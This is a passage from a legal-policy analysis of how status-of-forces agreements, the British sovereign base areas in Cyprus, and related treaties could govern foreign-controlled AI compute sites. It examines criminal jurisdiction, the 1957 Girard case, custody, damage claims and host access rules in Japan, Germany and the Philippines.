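# Status-of-forces agreements and sovereign base areas as legal models for foreign-controlled compute sites

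## Why does it matter whose law governs a compute site abroad?

Status-of-forces agreements and sovereign base areas are legal arrangements under which one state runs military installations on or beside another's land. Under a status-of-forces agreement (SOFA), the host state keeps its territory, and a treaty settles which country's law and courts apply to the foreign forces there. A sovereign base area (SBA) is land that never became part of the host's territory. The only two SBAs are British and are on the island of Cyprus.

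Governments and companies are now putting compute sites on foreign land. A compute site is a data centre, with its power and cooling, that holds enough AI chips to train or run advanced models. Some of these sites may come under the control of a foreign state or a coalition of states (the "controlling state"). The controlling state and the host would then have to agree on whose law applies, and the legal arrangements for military bases abroad are the obvious place to look for a model.

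*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The biggest planned sites will draw gigawatts, and one gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost. But the most sensitive asset at a site may be the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere.

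### Why build on foreign land?

The most common reason is electricity, especially how soon a site can get it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In the American case, a one-year delay cost about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, more than the $441 million or so that doubling the price of electricity cost. Their estimates of the time from project approval to running chips range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24. The Emirati figure excludes any delay from the 2026 war with Iran.

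Domestic politics also gives companies a reason to build abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes bipartisan bills for statewide moratoriums on new data centres, and county moratoriums already in force. *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that technology companies may turn to Latin America. The Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* reports that Together AI, an American startup, has agreed with Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company to build a 250-megawatt data centre in the kingdom.

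A government does not control a compute site abroad just because one of its companies built it. Allied projects come closer to giving it that control. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build advanced AI data centres, and the US Department of Commerce said that American companies would operate data centres in the Emirates under its agreement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a wider coalition of democracies that would pool land, electricity and capital. The coalition would be a loose network of partners with no formal international structure, so the proposal leaves open who would govern any particular site.

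Arms control is another reason the governing law matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. It covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard data-centre chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that concentrating chips makes monitoring easier, because fewer governments have to take part. Concentration would also leave some countries dependent on chips in another country's territory, and they would want to know what the host government could do to those chips.

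### What happens if nobody agrees otherwise

By default, a data centre falls under the law of the place where it stands, whoever paid for it. International lawyers call this the territorial principle. It gives the host state a great deal of authority over the site, which lawyers divide into three powers.

The power to prescribe is the power to make rules, such as a law requiring a licence for large training runs. The power to adjudicate lets the host's courts try a technician for stealing chips, and the power to enforce lets the host's police enter the building and remove the servers. A state can often prescribe rules beyond its borders, since international law allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are (the nationality principle). It generally cannot enforce those rules on another state's territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus*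 case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power there unless some rule permits it. A controlling state that relied only on its own statutes could therefore make rules for its site but could not send police there to enforce them.

Brookings warns that a host government may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the advantage to the host, which can more easily tax, inspect and bargain with a firm that has invested in the country than with one that serves it from another continent.

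Four terms come up whenever states bargain over this default, and people often run them together.

- **Sovereignty** is supreme authority over a territory. Ramstein, the large American air base in Germany, is German soil, and no number of American aircraft changes that.
- **Jurisdiction** is the authority to make law for people and events, and to apply it. A state can have some of it without sovereignty: an American court-martial can try an American airman for something done at Ramstein.
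- **Immunity** protects a person, a state or its property from another state's courts or enforcement. A diplomat who drives drunk has broken the host's law, but the host cannot put the diplomat on trial unless the diplomat's own government gives up the immunity.
- **Inviolability** keeps officials out of a place and away from what is in it. Police may not follow a suspect into an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission.

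An embassy remains the host state's territory and the host's law applies there, but inviolability and immunity limit how the host can enforce that law. Governments seek this kind of protection when they put data in a "data embassy", a data centre abroad whose contents are protected for their benefit by a treaty or statute. Lawyers at Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, equate "embassy" status for a data centre with foreign sovereign immunity. A compute site could have one of these protections and lack another. For example, the host's police might be barred from entering the site while its engineers could still be tried in the host's courts.

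### Claims already overlap

Most data centres abroad have no special treaty, and more than one government can already claim authority over many of them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question and then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

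| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects but account for 48% of the investment because their projects are more expensive. Under the nationality principle, each of these operators gives Washington what the study calls a jurisdictional hook, a legal basis for claiming authority over a facility in another country. The researchers combined the 48% figure with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They calculated that about 76% of global capacity, or 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), is potentially within reach of American law.

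These figures are rough. More than a third of the investment has no identified operator, partly because the dataset includes planned projects that have not yet named one. Where the operator is known, the American share of investment rises to about 75%. The search question also included "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial ones. The data also stop before the Gulf agreements of 2025. These limitations may change the exact percentage, but probably not the general pattern that a country can host a data centre while a foreign company runs it.

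Richardson and colleagues also distinguish between asserting jurisdiction over a data centre and controlling it. Whether a government can get at the data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states concerned. Suppose the US government orders an American operator to shut down a customer's training run, and the host government orders the operator to keep it going. Both governments have a credible legal claim, but the operator cannot obey both. The US government can fine the parent company, and the host government can send police to the control room.

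### Two ways of settling it in advance

Armed forces abroad raised this problem long before data centres did. A soldier stationed in another country is subject to the military law of one state while on the territory of another, and the two states usually settle the resulting questions in a SOFA. The soldier's own country is called the "sending State" and the host the "receiving State". The treaty sets out which of them may try which offences, and also covers matters such as taxes and damage claims. The best-known SOFA was signed by the NATO members in 1951, and the United States has some form of SOFA with more than 100 countries. The host remains sovereign throughout. A SOFA deals with the status of people and property, while the right to use a particular piece of land, and for how long, usually comes from a separate base-rights agreement.

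In Cyprus, by contrast, Britain kept sovereignty over two areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, when the island became independent in 1960. The treaty that established the republic defined its territory as the island except for these areas, which "shall remain under the sovereignty of the United Kingdom". The German broadcaster DW reports that they cover 254 square kilometres, about 3% of the island. Britain has no lease on them that could expire. The areas have their own administration and court, but the laws for Cypriots there are, as far as possible, the same as the republic's, according to the CIA's reference page on Akrotiri.

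Britain already held this land and declined to hand it over. A state that wanted a new SBA today would have to obtain territory from another state, which is much harder. In January 2026, officials described a plan for American bases in Greenland modelled on the British ones, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus style solution touted for future of Greenland* (2026). Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) explains that the United States would acquire sovereign title to its main base there. Verfassungsblog's *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law* (2026) argues that neither Denmark nor NATO could validly agree to such a transfer.

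### What a site agreement would have to settle

Whichever form the parties choose, they have to decide whether the controlling state will own the land, lease it for a fixed term or only have permission to use it. That decision affects how easily the host can later change its mind.

They also have to decide who may enter. The host will want access for its fire inspectors and police, and perhaps its tax officials. The controlling state will worry that any visitor could be an intelligence officer interested in the model weights. The two states must also agree whose courts would try a guard who shoots an intruder or an engineer who sells a copy of the weights. Many of the staff would probably be employees of private companies, whom an agreement written for soldiers may not cover.

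Electricity supply may matter more than any of this. A host that controls the grid can stop a compute site without entering it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that officials in the Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, and presumably officials could also direct the utilities to do the opposite. Supplies raise a similar difficulty, since chips and servers need replacing every three to six years and the replacements have to clear customs.

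Finally, the agreement has to specify how much notice either side must give to end it, who keeps the buildings and the chips, and who makes sure that no copy of the weights stays behind. Brookings expects host states to gain leverage in a crisis because moving a data centre costs so much. It also identifies the risk of attack by third parties, which no clause can remove because the agreement binds only those who sign it. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

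No one appears to have published a SOFA or an SBA designed for a compute site. The United States asked for diplomatic immunity at a planned AI hub in the Philippines, but the Philippine agency that manages the land refused, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. The closest thing to a general template is the "digital embassy" framework in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which extends the data embassy from stored data to computing and relies on bilateral treaties or host-country statutes. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) discusses similar arrangements and acknowledges uncertainty about how far such guarantees would hold under political pressure.

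Military bases have faced that kind of pressure many times, which is the main reason to study them here. The comparison has to rest on the treaties themselves and on partial analogies, because a base houses troops under military command, while a compute site would mostly house machines, many of them doing commercial work.

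## How does a status-of-forces agreement divide criminal jurisdiction?

SOFAs most often address which country may prosecute a member of the visiting force. American agreements range from one page to more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)*. Article VII of the NATO agreement contains the rules on prosecution, and the United States and Japan adopted nearly the same text in 1953.

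The NATO negotiators worked from an American draft, which borrowed from an earlier agreement that five of the allies had signed but never ratified. Snee (1966), in *NATO Agreements on Status*, a collection of the negotiating records, describes Article VII as "difficult and controversial". Part of the controversy was that some American critics believed international law already gave a country exclusive jurisdiction over its troops wherever they were stationed, so they saw the treaty as handing American soldiers to foreign courts. Rouse and Baldwin (1957), in *The Exercise of Criminal Jurisdiction Under the Nato Status of Forces Agreement*, point out that one edition of a leading treatise treated forces abroad as outside the host's jurisdiction, while the next edition attributed that view only to "some".

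The US government rejected the critics' view and relied on the territorial principle. Benjamin Forman, a Defense Department lawyer, told senators in 1962 that without these agreements the United States would have no right to exercise jurisdiction in a host country.

### Whom does the treaty cover?

Article I of the treaty, which Britain published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces* (1955), defines three groups of people:

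- The **force** consists of members of the sending state's armed services who are in the host state in connection with their official duties.
- The **civilian component** consists of civilians who accompany the force and work for one of its armed services. Host nationals, people who ordinarily live in the host state, stateless people and nationals of countries outside NATO do not qualify.
- **Dependents** are the spouses and dependent children of people in the other two groups.

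These definitions would leave out most of the people at a compute site. An AI company's engineer and an energy ministry's civil servant do not work for an armed service. An Indian chip specialist would not qualify even if the US Air Force hired her directly, because India is not a member of NATO. A technician from the nearest town would not qualify either. Article VII would not protect any of these people, and the host's courts could try them like any other foreigner or resident.

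The controlling state might also have no court of its own that could try civilian staff. Article VII allows the sending state's military authorities to try people who are subject to its military law, but each state's domestic law determines who those people are. In January 1960 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution barred peacetime courts-martial of civilian employees and dependents, even though the treaty allowed them.

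Forman's testimony, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Operation of Article VII, NATO Status of Forces Treaty* (1962), shows that the US government had still not agreed on a remedy two years later. Meanwhile, commanders punished minor offences by withdrawing privileges and licences, and host governments often seem to have accepted this. Of 1,022 new cases involving American civilians in the year to November 1961, hosts kept only 321 for their own courts. Congress provided a better remedy in 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which allows ordinary federal courts to try civilians who work for or accompany the armed forces abroad. The act would probably not cover the staff of a purely commercial compute site, since they do neither.

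Governments can extend a SOFA to contractors and other outsiders. Rouse and Baldwin note that a 1954 agreement with Turkey placed staff of the Red Cross and the United Service Organizations, a charity that entertains troops, under American military law. Article 73 of Germany's 1959 supplement to the NATO agreement is closer to data-centre work. It treats technical experts, including people who set up, operate or maintain equipment, as part of the civilian component if they exclusively serve the force. Staff at a site that also sold computing to commercial customers would have trouble meeting that requirement. By contrast, the 2008 security agreement between the United States and Iraq gave Iraq the primary right to try American contractors.

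### Who may try which offence?

Members of the force, civilian employees and dependents all have a duty to respect the host's law. Article VII begins by giving both states jurisdiction over them. The sending state's military authorities may apply their own criminal and disciplinary law inside the host state, and the host may try all three groups for offences committed on its territory. The rest of the article deals with cases where both states have jurisdiction.

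#### When only one state's law applies

If an act is an offence under only one state's law, that state has exclusive jurisdiction. A soldier who disobeys an order has broken the sending state's military law but probably no law of the host, so only the sending state can try the soldier. The same rule covers offences against a state's security, which the treaty defines as treason, sabotage, espionage and breaches of laws on official or defence secrets.

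Under this rule, the host could prosecute an officer for following the controlling state's orders. Suppose the host makes it a crime to train a model above a certain size without a licence, and the controlling state has no such law. An officer who carries out such a run on orders commits an offence only under the host's law, so the host has exclusive jurisdiction. The official-duty rule does not change this, because it applies only when both states may try the act.

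American personnel might avoid this result. US military law has a broad offence that covers "all conduct of a nature to bring discredit upon the armed forces" (quoted by Rouse and Baldwin). A military prosecutor could argue that breaking the host's AI law fits that description and that jurisdiction is therefore concurrent. A state with a narrower military code would have to copy the host's offence into its own law or negotiate an exception.

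#### When both states' laws apply

Most ordinary crimes, such as theft and assault, break the law of both states. The two states then have concurrent jurisdiction, and Article VII determines which one has the primary right, meaning the right to decide first whether to prosecute.

When both states have jurisdiction, the sending state has the primary right to exercise it over members of its force and civilian component for two kinds of offence. The first is an offence solely against that state's property or security, or solely against the person or property of a dependent or another member of the force or civilian component. The second is an offence "arising out of any act or omission done in the performance of official duty". The host state has the primary right in all other concurrent cases, including every case in which the accused is a dependent.

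Under these rules, jurisdiction over the theft of model weights depends heavily on who owns them. If a sergeant copies weights that belong to the sending state's defence ministry, the offence is against that state's property, and its military authorities have the primary right to prosecute. If the weights belong to a private company, the company is also a victim, so the offence is not "solely" against the sending state, as the treaty requires, even if the theft damaged that state's security. Copying weights for sale is also not part of anyone's official duty. The host would therefore probably have the primary right to prosecute a theft that the sending state might consider a national-security emergency.

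The sending state may not try host nationals or residents unless they belong to its force. If a local cleaner stole model weights, the controlling state would depend on the host to have a suitable law and to prosecute under it. Article VII partly addresses this by requiring each state to seek whatever legislation it thinks necessary to protect the other's installations, equipment, records and official information. A compute-site agreement could explicitly add model weights to that list.

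The article also protects defendants. A person tried by one state may not be tried again for the same offence in the same territory, although the sending state may still impose military discipline. Anyone on trial in the host's courts has the right to a prompt trial, a lawyer, an interpreter if necessary and contact with a representative of the sending government.

These are peacetime rules. Article XV, reprinted in Stanger's *Criminal Jurisdiction Over Visiting Armed Forces*, lets a party suspend any provision on 60 days' notice during hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies. According to Forman, American negotiators had warned the other allies that the United States would insist on exclusive jurisdiction over its troops in wartime.

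### Who decides what counts as official duty?

Article VII does not specify who decides whether an act was part of someone's official duty. The working group that drafted it thought only the force's own authorities could decide this. In the minutes quoted by Rouse and Baldwin, the group ruled out an arbitrator because it thought punishment had to be prompt. The treaty does use an arbitrator to settle the same question in civil claims for damage.

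The United States and Japan worked out a more detailed procedure. An American commander would certify that the suspect had been on official duty, and the Japanese prosecutor could reply that there was proof to the contrary. A Joint Committee of the two governments would then try to settle the dispute. If it failed, the dispute would go to the governments themselves. The case of William Girard, an American soldier, tested this procedure in 1957.

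#### The shooting

According to the account of the facts that the U.S. Supreme Court published with its opinion, Girard's company was training on January 30, 1957, at Camp Weir, a range that Japan provided for part-time use. Local people regularly came there to gather empty brass cartridge cases. So many came that morning that the American colonel replaced live ammunition with blanks for the afternoon.

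A lieutenant ordered Girard and another soldier, Victor Nickel, to guard a machine gun and some clothing. Girard twice put an empty cartridge case in his rifle's grenade launcher and fired it with a blank. The second case hit a woman named Naka Sakai in the back as she moved away from him, and killed her. Nickel eventually told investigators that Girard had asked him to throw out empty cases to lure people closer. Girard denied luring anyone and insisted he had only meant to scare people off.

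#### The dispute

On February 7 Girard's company commander certified that Girard had been performing his official duty and had fired "as a warning". Two days later the chief prosecutor in Maebashi replied in one sentence that his office considered that there was proof to the contrary.

Japan's representatives agreed that Girard had been on duty but argued that the shooting had nothing to do with guarding the machine gun, which was never in danger. The American side relied on Girard's own statement about his purpose and suggested that, even if he was mistaken about the need to fire, he had been trying to protect the gun.

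The disagreement was partly about whether "official duty" covers everything people do while on duty or only what their duties require. Girard's case looked weak under the American forces' own guidance. A circular of January 1956 had limited the term to what a person's duties required and said that a "substantial departure" from those duties would usually fall outside it.

Officials in Washington also had doubts. The U.S. Department of the Army's *Telegram from the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1957) called the question "admittedly a close one" but authorised the command in Japan to keep claiming the primary right. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Japan* called the official-duty argument "of dubious validity".

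#### The deal and the trial

The Army did not want a Japanese court to decide questions of official duty, and it expected diplomatic talks to fail. It therefore authorised its representative on the Joint Committee to let Japan try Girard if the deadlock continued. On May 16 the United States agreed not to exercise jurisdiction, without conceding that the shooting had been outside Girard's official duty.

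*Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, sent to the Secretary of State, describes a confidential part of the agreement. Japan promised to charge Girard with nothing more serious than wounding resulting in death, which carried two to fifteen years in prison, and to recommend that the court reduce the sentence as far as practicable. The Army had authorised the handover without consulting the State Department.

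Girard went to court in Washington to prevent his transfer, and a district judge barred the government from handing him over. The Supreme Court reversed that order on July 11. It held that a sovereign nation has exclusive jurisdiction over offences within its borders unless it agrees to give some of it up. Japan had given up some jurisdiction on terms that included the waiver procedure. The justices found nothing in the Constitution or in later legislation that barred the US government from using it. They did not decide whether Girard had been acting in the performance of official duty.

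At the trial in Maebashi, the prosecutor asked for five years in prison. In November the judges found Girard guilty and gave him a three-year sentence, suspended for four years, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Time reported that the chief judge blamed the shooting on a "childish whim" and criticised the American authorities in charge of the range.

Girard's case was apparently the first in which the United States waived its primary right in Japan under the 1953 rules. A note to Murphy (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Murphy)*, explains that the two sides had resolved earlier disputes over official duty case by case, without a waiver. One State Department lawyer doubted that Girard's case involved a waiver, because nobody had established that the United States had the primary right.

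At a compute site the same argument could be harder to settle, because an engineer's duties are less clearly defined than a guard's. Suppose a technician in the civilian component switches off a fire alarm to keep a training run going, and a local electrician dies in the fire that follows. The controlling state could certify that the technician was performing official duties, and the host could answer that ignoring safety rules was a substantial departure from those duties. An agreement could make such disputes less likely by defining official duties, or could at least name someone to resolve them by a deadline.

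### How often do hosts waive their right?

A state that lacks the primary right can ask the other state to waive it. The other state must give "sympathetic consideration" to a request that the asking state considers particularly important, but it can still refuse.

In practice, hosts waived their right in most cases involving American troops. Military lawyers told the Senate committee in 1962 that hosts worldwide had waived it in 58.33% of cases in the year to November 1960 and 58.01% (6,198 of 10,685) in the year to November 1961. The rate varied widely between countries.

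| Host state, year to November 1961 | Cases waived to the United States |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | All 188 |
| Japan | 2,188 of 2,352 military cases (93%) |
| France | 3,303 of 3,832 military cases (86%) |
| Italy | 50 cases (26% of military cases) |
| Canada | 14 of 327 |
| Iceland | None of 196 |

Some of the differences came from side agreements. The Netherlands and Greece had promised to grant American requests except in cases of particular importance to them. Greece's rate was also about 93%. Germany had agreed to waive its primary right automatically once its supplement to the NATO agreement took effect, but it could recall a waiver within three weeks if important interests of German justice required a trial in Germany.

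Turkey had signed the same NATO text as France but refused almost all requests, reportedly because Turkish law did not authorise its officials to grant them. American commanders complained about long trials and about drivers in fatal accidents facing at least 20 months in prison. The same treaty clause could therefore produce almost opposite results, depending on the host's domestic law and willingness to cooperate.

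The figures are of little use for judging how hosts handled serious crimes, because nearly three-quarters of the 11,707 cases in the later year, including those against civilians, were traffic offences. Foreign courts tried 4,254 cases and imposed only a reprimand or fine in 3,730 of them. Only 114 cases ended in an unsuspended prison sentence. Some senators thought foreign courts had been lenient, and the military witnesses agreed that sentences were generally lighter than those of courts-martial.

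These statistics are also more than sixty years old, and they describe young soldiers with cars rather than engineers with valuable secrets. A host may willingly give up a speeding case but be much less willing to give up one about what a foreign government is doing with an AI model. A controlling state that needs certainty would do better with an automatic waiver like Germany's than with a promise of sympathetic consideration. Even then, the host could recall the waiver, and that power would probably matter in the cases the controlling state cared about most.

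### Who holds the suspect and the evidence?

The primary right determines which state may prosecute first, while separate rules determine who holds the suspect before trial. Under Article VII, if the host will try a member of the force or civilian component whom the sending state already holds, the sending state keeps custody until the host brings charges. If the host makes the arrest, it must promptly notify the sending state's military authorities. The two states must help each other make arrests and hand suspects over to whichever state will try them.

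Japan's SOFA contains the same custody rule, which caused a crisis there in 1995. That September, three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl in Okinawa. Japan had the primary right to try them, since nobody could plausibly claim they were on official duty. But the United States kept the suspects in custody until Japanese prosecutors indicted them. Outrage was widespread in Okinawa, where many people saw the delay as evidence that the agreement put American servicemen above Japanese law.

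In October 1995, Japan and the United States changed their custody practice without amending the treaty. The United States agreed to give sympathetic consideration to Japanese requests for custody before indictment in cases of murder or rape, and to take account of Japan's views in other serious cases. Japan did not gain a right to custody, because the decision remained with the United States.

A compute-site agreement would need to address custody even if the two states had agreed which of them would try a suspect. Suppose the site's guards detain a member of the civilian component on suspicion of stealing model weights. Under the NATO rule, the controlling state could hold and question the suspect until the host brought charges, and the host's investigators would need the controlling state's cooperation to get access to the suspect.

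Evidence would be even more sensitive. Article VII requires both states to help with investigations, including the seizure of objects connected with an offence and, "in proper cases", their transfer to the other side. The state that hands over an object may require its return within a set time. This works for a rifle but not for a server containing model weights, because the recipient could copy the weights before returning the server. The parties could instead agree to have investigators examine the machine on site, or to have the controlling state provide logs with the weights removed, though the host would then have to trust that the logs were complete.

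### Can a sending state get more than shared jurisdiction?

Some agreements give the visiting force much stronger protection than Article VII. Before the German supplement took effect, earlier conventions in practice gave the United States exclusive jurisdiction over its military personnel in West Germany. The Congressional Research Service also cites an agreement with Mongolia, under which Mongolian authorities must refer any crime by a member of the US forces to American authorities, who investigate it and decide what to do. If the alleged crime had nothing to do with official duty, Mongolia may ask the United States to waive jurisdiction, but the United States only has to consider the request sympathetically. In effect, this reverses the NATO rule for ordinary off-duty crimes, under which the visiting force has to ask the host for a waiver.

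Other agreements borrow from diplomatic law. A single sentence may give American personnel a status equivalent to that of an embassy's administrative and technical staff, who are immune from the host's criminal jurisdiction under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. This immunity also covers off-duty acts, so criminal jurisdiction does not depend on whether an act was part of official duty.

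The United States obtained this status for its military and civilian defence personnel in Afghanistan under an agreement in force from 2003. They were also immune from civil and administrative proceedings, except over acts outside their duties. Afghanistan explicitly authorised the United States to exercise criminal jurisdiction over them and could not surrender them to another state or an international tribunal without American consent. When an American soldier was accused of killing Afghan civilians in March 2012, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the United States would have jurisdiction over the prosecution.

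Afghan-style status would solve some of a controlling state's problems. Unless that state waived immunity, the host could not prosecute a protected employee for stealing a company's weights, or for an unlicensed training run, even if the controlling state had no law against such a run. But the host would give up in advance the right to try these people for any crime, including crimes against its own citizens, and the Okinawa case suggests how badly the public may react even to a delay in gaining custody of suspects.

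Copying the Afghan text would also not automatically protect the people who run the site. It covered personnel of the US Department of Defense, and according to the Congressional Research Service it did not appear to give contractors immunity. A controlling state that wanted embassy-level protection for a cloud company's engineers would have to name them in the agreement and pass a law allowing its own courts to try them, if it did not already have one.

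## Who pays for damage, and who may enter a foreign base?

A compute site is probably more likely to harm its neighbours by accident than through crime. Backup batteries can catch fire, and diesel from emergency generators can leak into groundwater. If a foreign government's staff cause the damage, state immunity may prevent the victims from suing that government in the host country's courts. Article VIII of the NATO SOFA avoids this problem by having the host government handle the victims' claims and then bill the sending state for most of the cost.

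### How does Article VIII divide the cost?

The rules depend on who suffered the damage and whether the person who caused it was performing official duties.

Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, as published by the UK Foreign Office, each member waives claims for damage to property that its armed services use if a member of another ally's forces caused the damage while carrying out NATO duties. Members also waive claims over the death or injury of their own service members on duty. A single arbitrator decides claims for damage to a host government's other property, such as a public school, unless the governments agree otherwise. The arbitrator must be a national of the host state who holds or has held high judicial office. Governments waive small claims of this kind, which in 1951 meant those under $1,400 for the United States and £500 for Britain.

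Private citizens and companies keep their right to claim compensation. If a member of the visiting force damages their property while on official duty, they file a claim with the host government, which handles it under the rules for damage by its own armed forces. The host pays the victim and sends the visiting force's government a proposed division of the cost. No reply within two months counts as acceptance. Victims can get a judgment against the individual who caused the damage, but they cannot enforce it if the case arose from official duties.

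A homeowner therefore never has to pursue a foreign government, but has only the rights that the host's law gives against its own army. Under Germany's supplement to the NATO agreement, in the version that the Dutch government publishes, a visiting force remains liable for damage even where German regulations do not bind it. If the German armed forces are also exempt from those regulations, however, the victim gets only what the German forces would have had to pay.

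#### An example: a fire that spreads

Suppose a technician in the civilian component makes a mistake while servicing backup batteries at a compute site and starts a fire that does €8 million of damage to nearby houses. The host pays the owners the full amount. If one sending state is responsible, it reimburses the host 75%, or €6 million, and the host bears the remaining €2 million.

If several states are responsible, as they might be at a site run by a coalition, they pay equal shares instead, and a host that was not responsible pays half as much as each of them. If *n* sending states (two or more) cause damage costing *T*, each of them pays 2*T*/(2*n* + 1) and the host pays *T*/(2*n* + 1).

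| Responsible for the €8 million fire | Host pays | Each sending state pays |
|---|---|---|
| One sending state | €2 million (25%) | €6 million |
| Two sending states | €1.6 million (20%) | €3.2 million |
| Four sending states | €0.89 million (11%) | €1.78 million |
| Two sending states and the host | €2.67 million (33%) | €2.67 million |

The host's share shrinks as the coalition grows, but it always pays something, even if it did nothing wrong. That may be reasonable between allies who defend each other. A country that hosts a compute site mainly for the jobs and tax revenue would have less reason to accept it, and might ask the controlling state to pay the full cost and carry insurance.

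#### Off-duty damage and unpaid bills

If the same technician crashes into a garden wall on a weekend trip, the host investigates and works out fair compensation. The sending state then decides whether to offer an *ex gratia* payment, which it makes without accepting a legal obligation. The wall's owner can still sue the technician personally in the host's courts, unless the owner has accepted a payment in full settlement. If the two governments disagree about whether someone was on official duty, the arbitrator's decision is final.

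Article VIII leaves contract claims out of this system, so an electrician whom the site has not paid would need another route. In Germany, disputes over goods and services that a force buys directly go to the German courts or an independent arbitration tribunal, unless Germany and the sending state have agreed otherwise. In court, the supplier sues the German federal government, which defends the case on the sending state's behalf and passes the bill to that state. Japan's SOFA allows the parties to ask the two governments' Joint Committee to conciliate, without giving up any right to sue.

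#### Where the rules would not reach

If a private company ran the site, its employees would usually not belong to the force or the civilian component. Article VIII would then cover the fire only if the force was legally responsible for it. Otherwise the neighbours would have to sue the company. That might be simpler, because a private company does not normally have state immunity, but it would help them only if the company had enough insurance or assets they could recover from.

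The procedure for private victims covers only damage in the host's territory. If a model running at the site disrupted a hospital's computers in a third country, the hospital could not use Article VIII to recover its losses. Even for victims inside the host state, the treaty does not specify whether corrupted files or a stolen database count as damage.

### What does a SOFA leave to other agreements?

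Article VIII of the NATO SOFA applies to a force that is already in the host country. The treaty's preamble leaves the decision to send forces, and any conditions the treaty does not set, to "separate arrangements" between the countries concerned. The Congressional Research Service says a SOFA generally does not authorise particular missions either.

The separate arrangements can be very specific. Germany's supplement requires a written agreement for each property a force occupies, which must record the property's size, type, location, condition, equipment and details of its use. Japan's SOFA is unusual in dealing with land as well as people. It grants the United States the use of "facilities and areas", but the two governments must agree on each one through the Joint Committee.

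The agreed purpose of a base could limit how a compute site there is used. Under Japan's SOFA, the United States must return land that it no longer needs for the purposes of the agreement, which exists to carry out a security treaty. The United States might have a good case for keeping a warehouse it had converted into a data centre for military intelligence, but renting the same computers to a film studio would be much harder to defend. The protocol to Germany's supplement is stricter and bars a force from exploiting its accommodation for economic benefit unless another provision allows it. A controlling state that wanted to sell spare computing capacity would have to negotiate that right explicitly.

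### Who may enter and whose rules apply inside?

The agreements with Japan, Germany and the Philippines give the host country very different amounts of control over what happens on a base. Japan's rules are in its 1960 SOFA with the United States, the *Agreement under Article VI of the Treaty of Mutual Co-operation and Security* (United Nations, 1960). Germany's rules are in the *NATO SOFA Supplementary Agreement*, as revised in 1993. The Philippine rules are in the *Agreement on Enhanced Defense Cooperation* (2014), which lets American forces use "agreed locations" that the Philippines still owns.

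| | Japan | Germany | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting force's powers | All measures necessary to operate, guard and control the site | All measures necessary for its defence responsibilities | Operational control for construction, plus the rights it needs for operational control or defence |
| Host's law inside | Personnel must respect it, and operations must show "due regard for the public safety" | Applies to the use of the site, except for internal matters with no foreseeable outside effect | The United States confirms that it intends to respect environmental, health and safety laws |
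| Host officials' access | Normally need American consent to search, seize or inspect | Access after notice, or at once in an emergency, subject to military security | Prompt access to the whole area, consistent with safety and security |

#### Japan: the visiting force controls the gate

Article III of Japan's SOFA gives the United States broad control over its bases there. The accompanying minutes allow it to install any "device" it considers appropriate, which would presumably include a computer. Japanese police may make an arrest on a guarded base with American consent, or while chasing someone they have caught committing a serious crime. They can also ask the American military to search a building for them.

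Japanese officials can visit by appointment. Under procedures on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, groups making official visits should apply at least 14 days ahead and have no more than 20 people. Such visits might be enough for a tour of a compute site, but two weeks' notice would give the operator ample time to stop a training run it wanted to hide.

#### Germany: the host's law comes inside

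Germany gained more access by renegotiating. According to a paper from the French Senate, the governments of the German federal states saw the old supplement as privileges for occupying forces. Germany asked for changes in June 1991, a few months after reunification. The government bill to approve the result, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Abkommen vom 18. März 1993* (1993), gave the changed legal, political and military situation as the reason for the talks. The changes entered into force only in March 1998, according to the *Agreement to amend the Agreement of 3 August 1959*.

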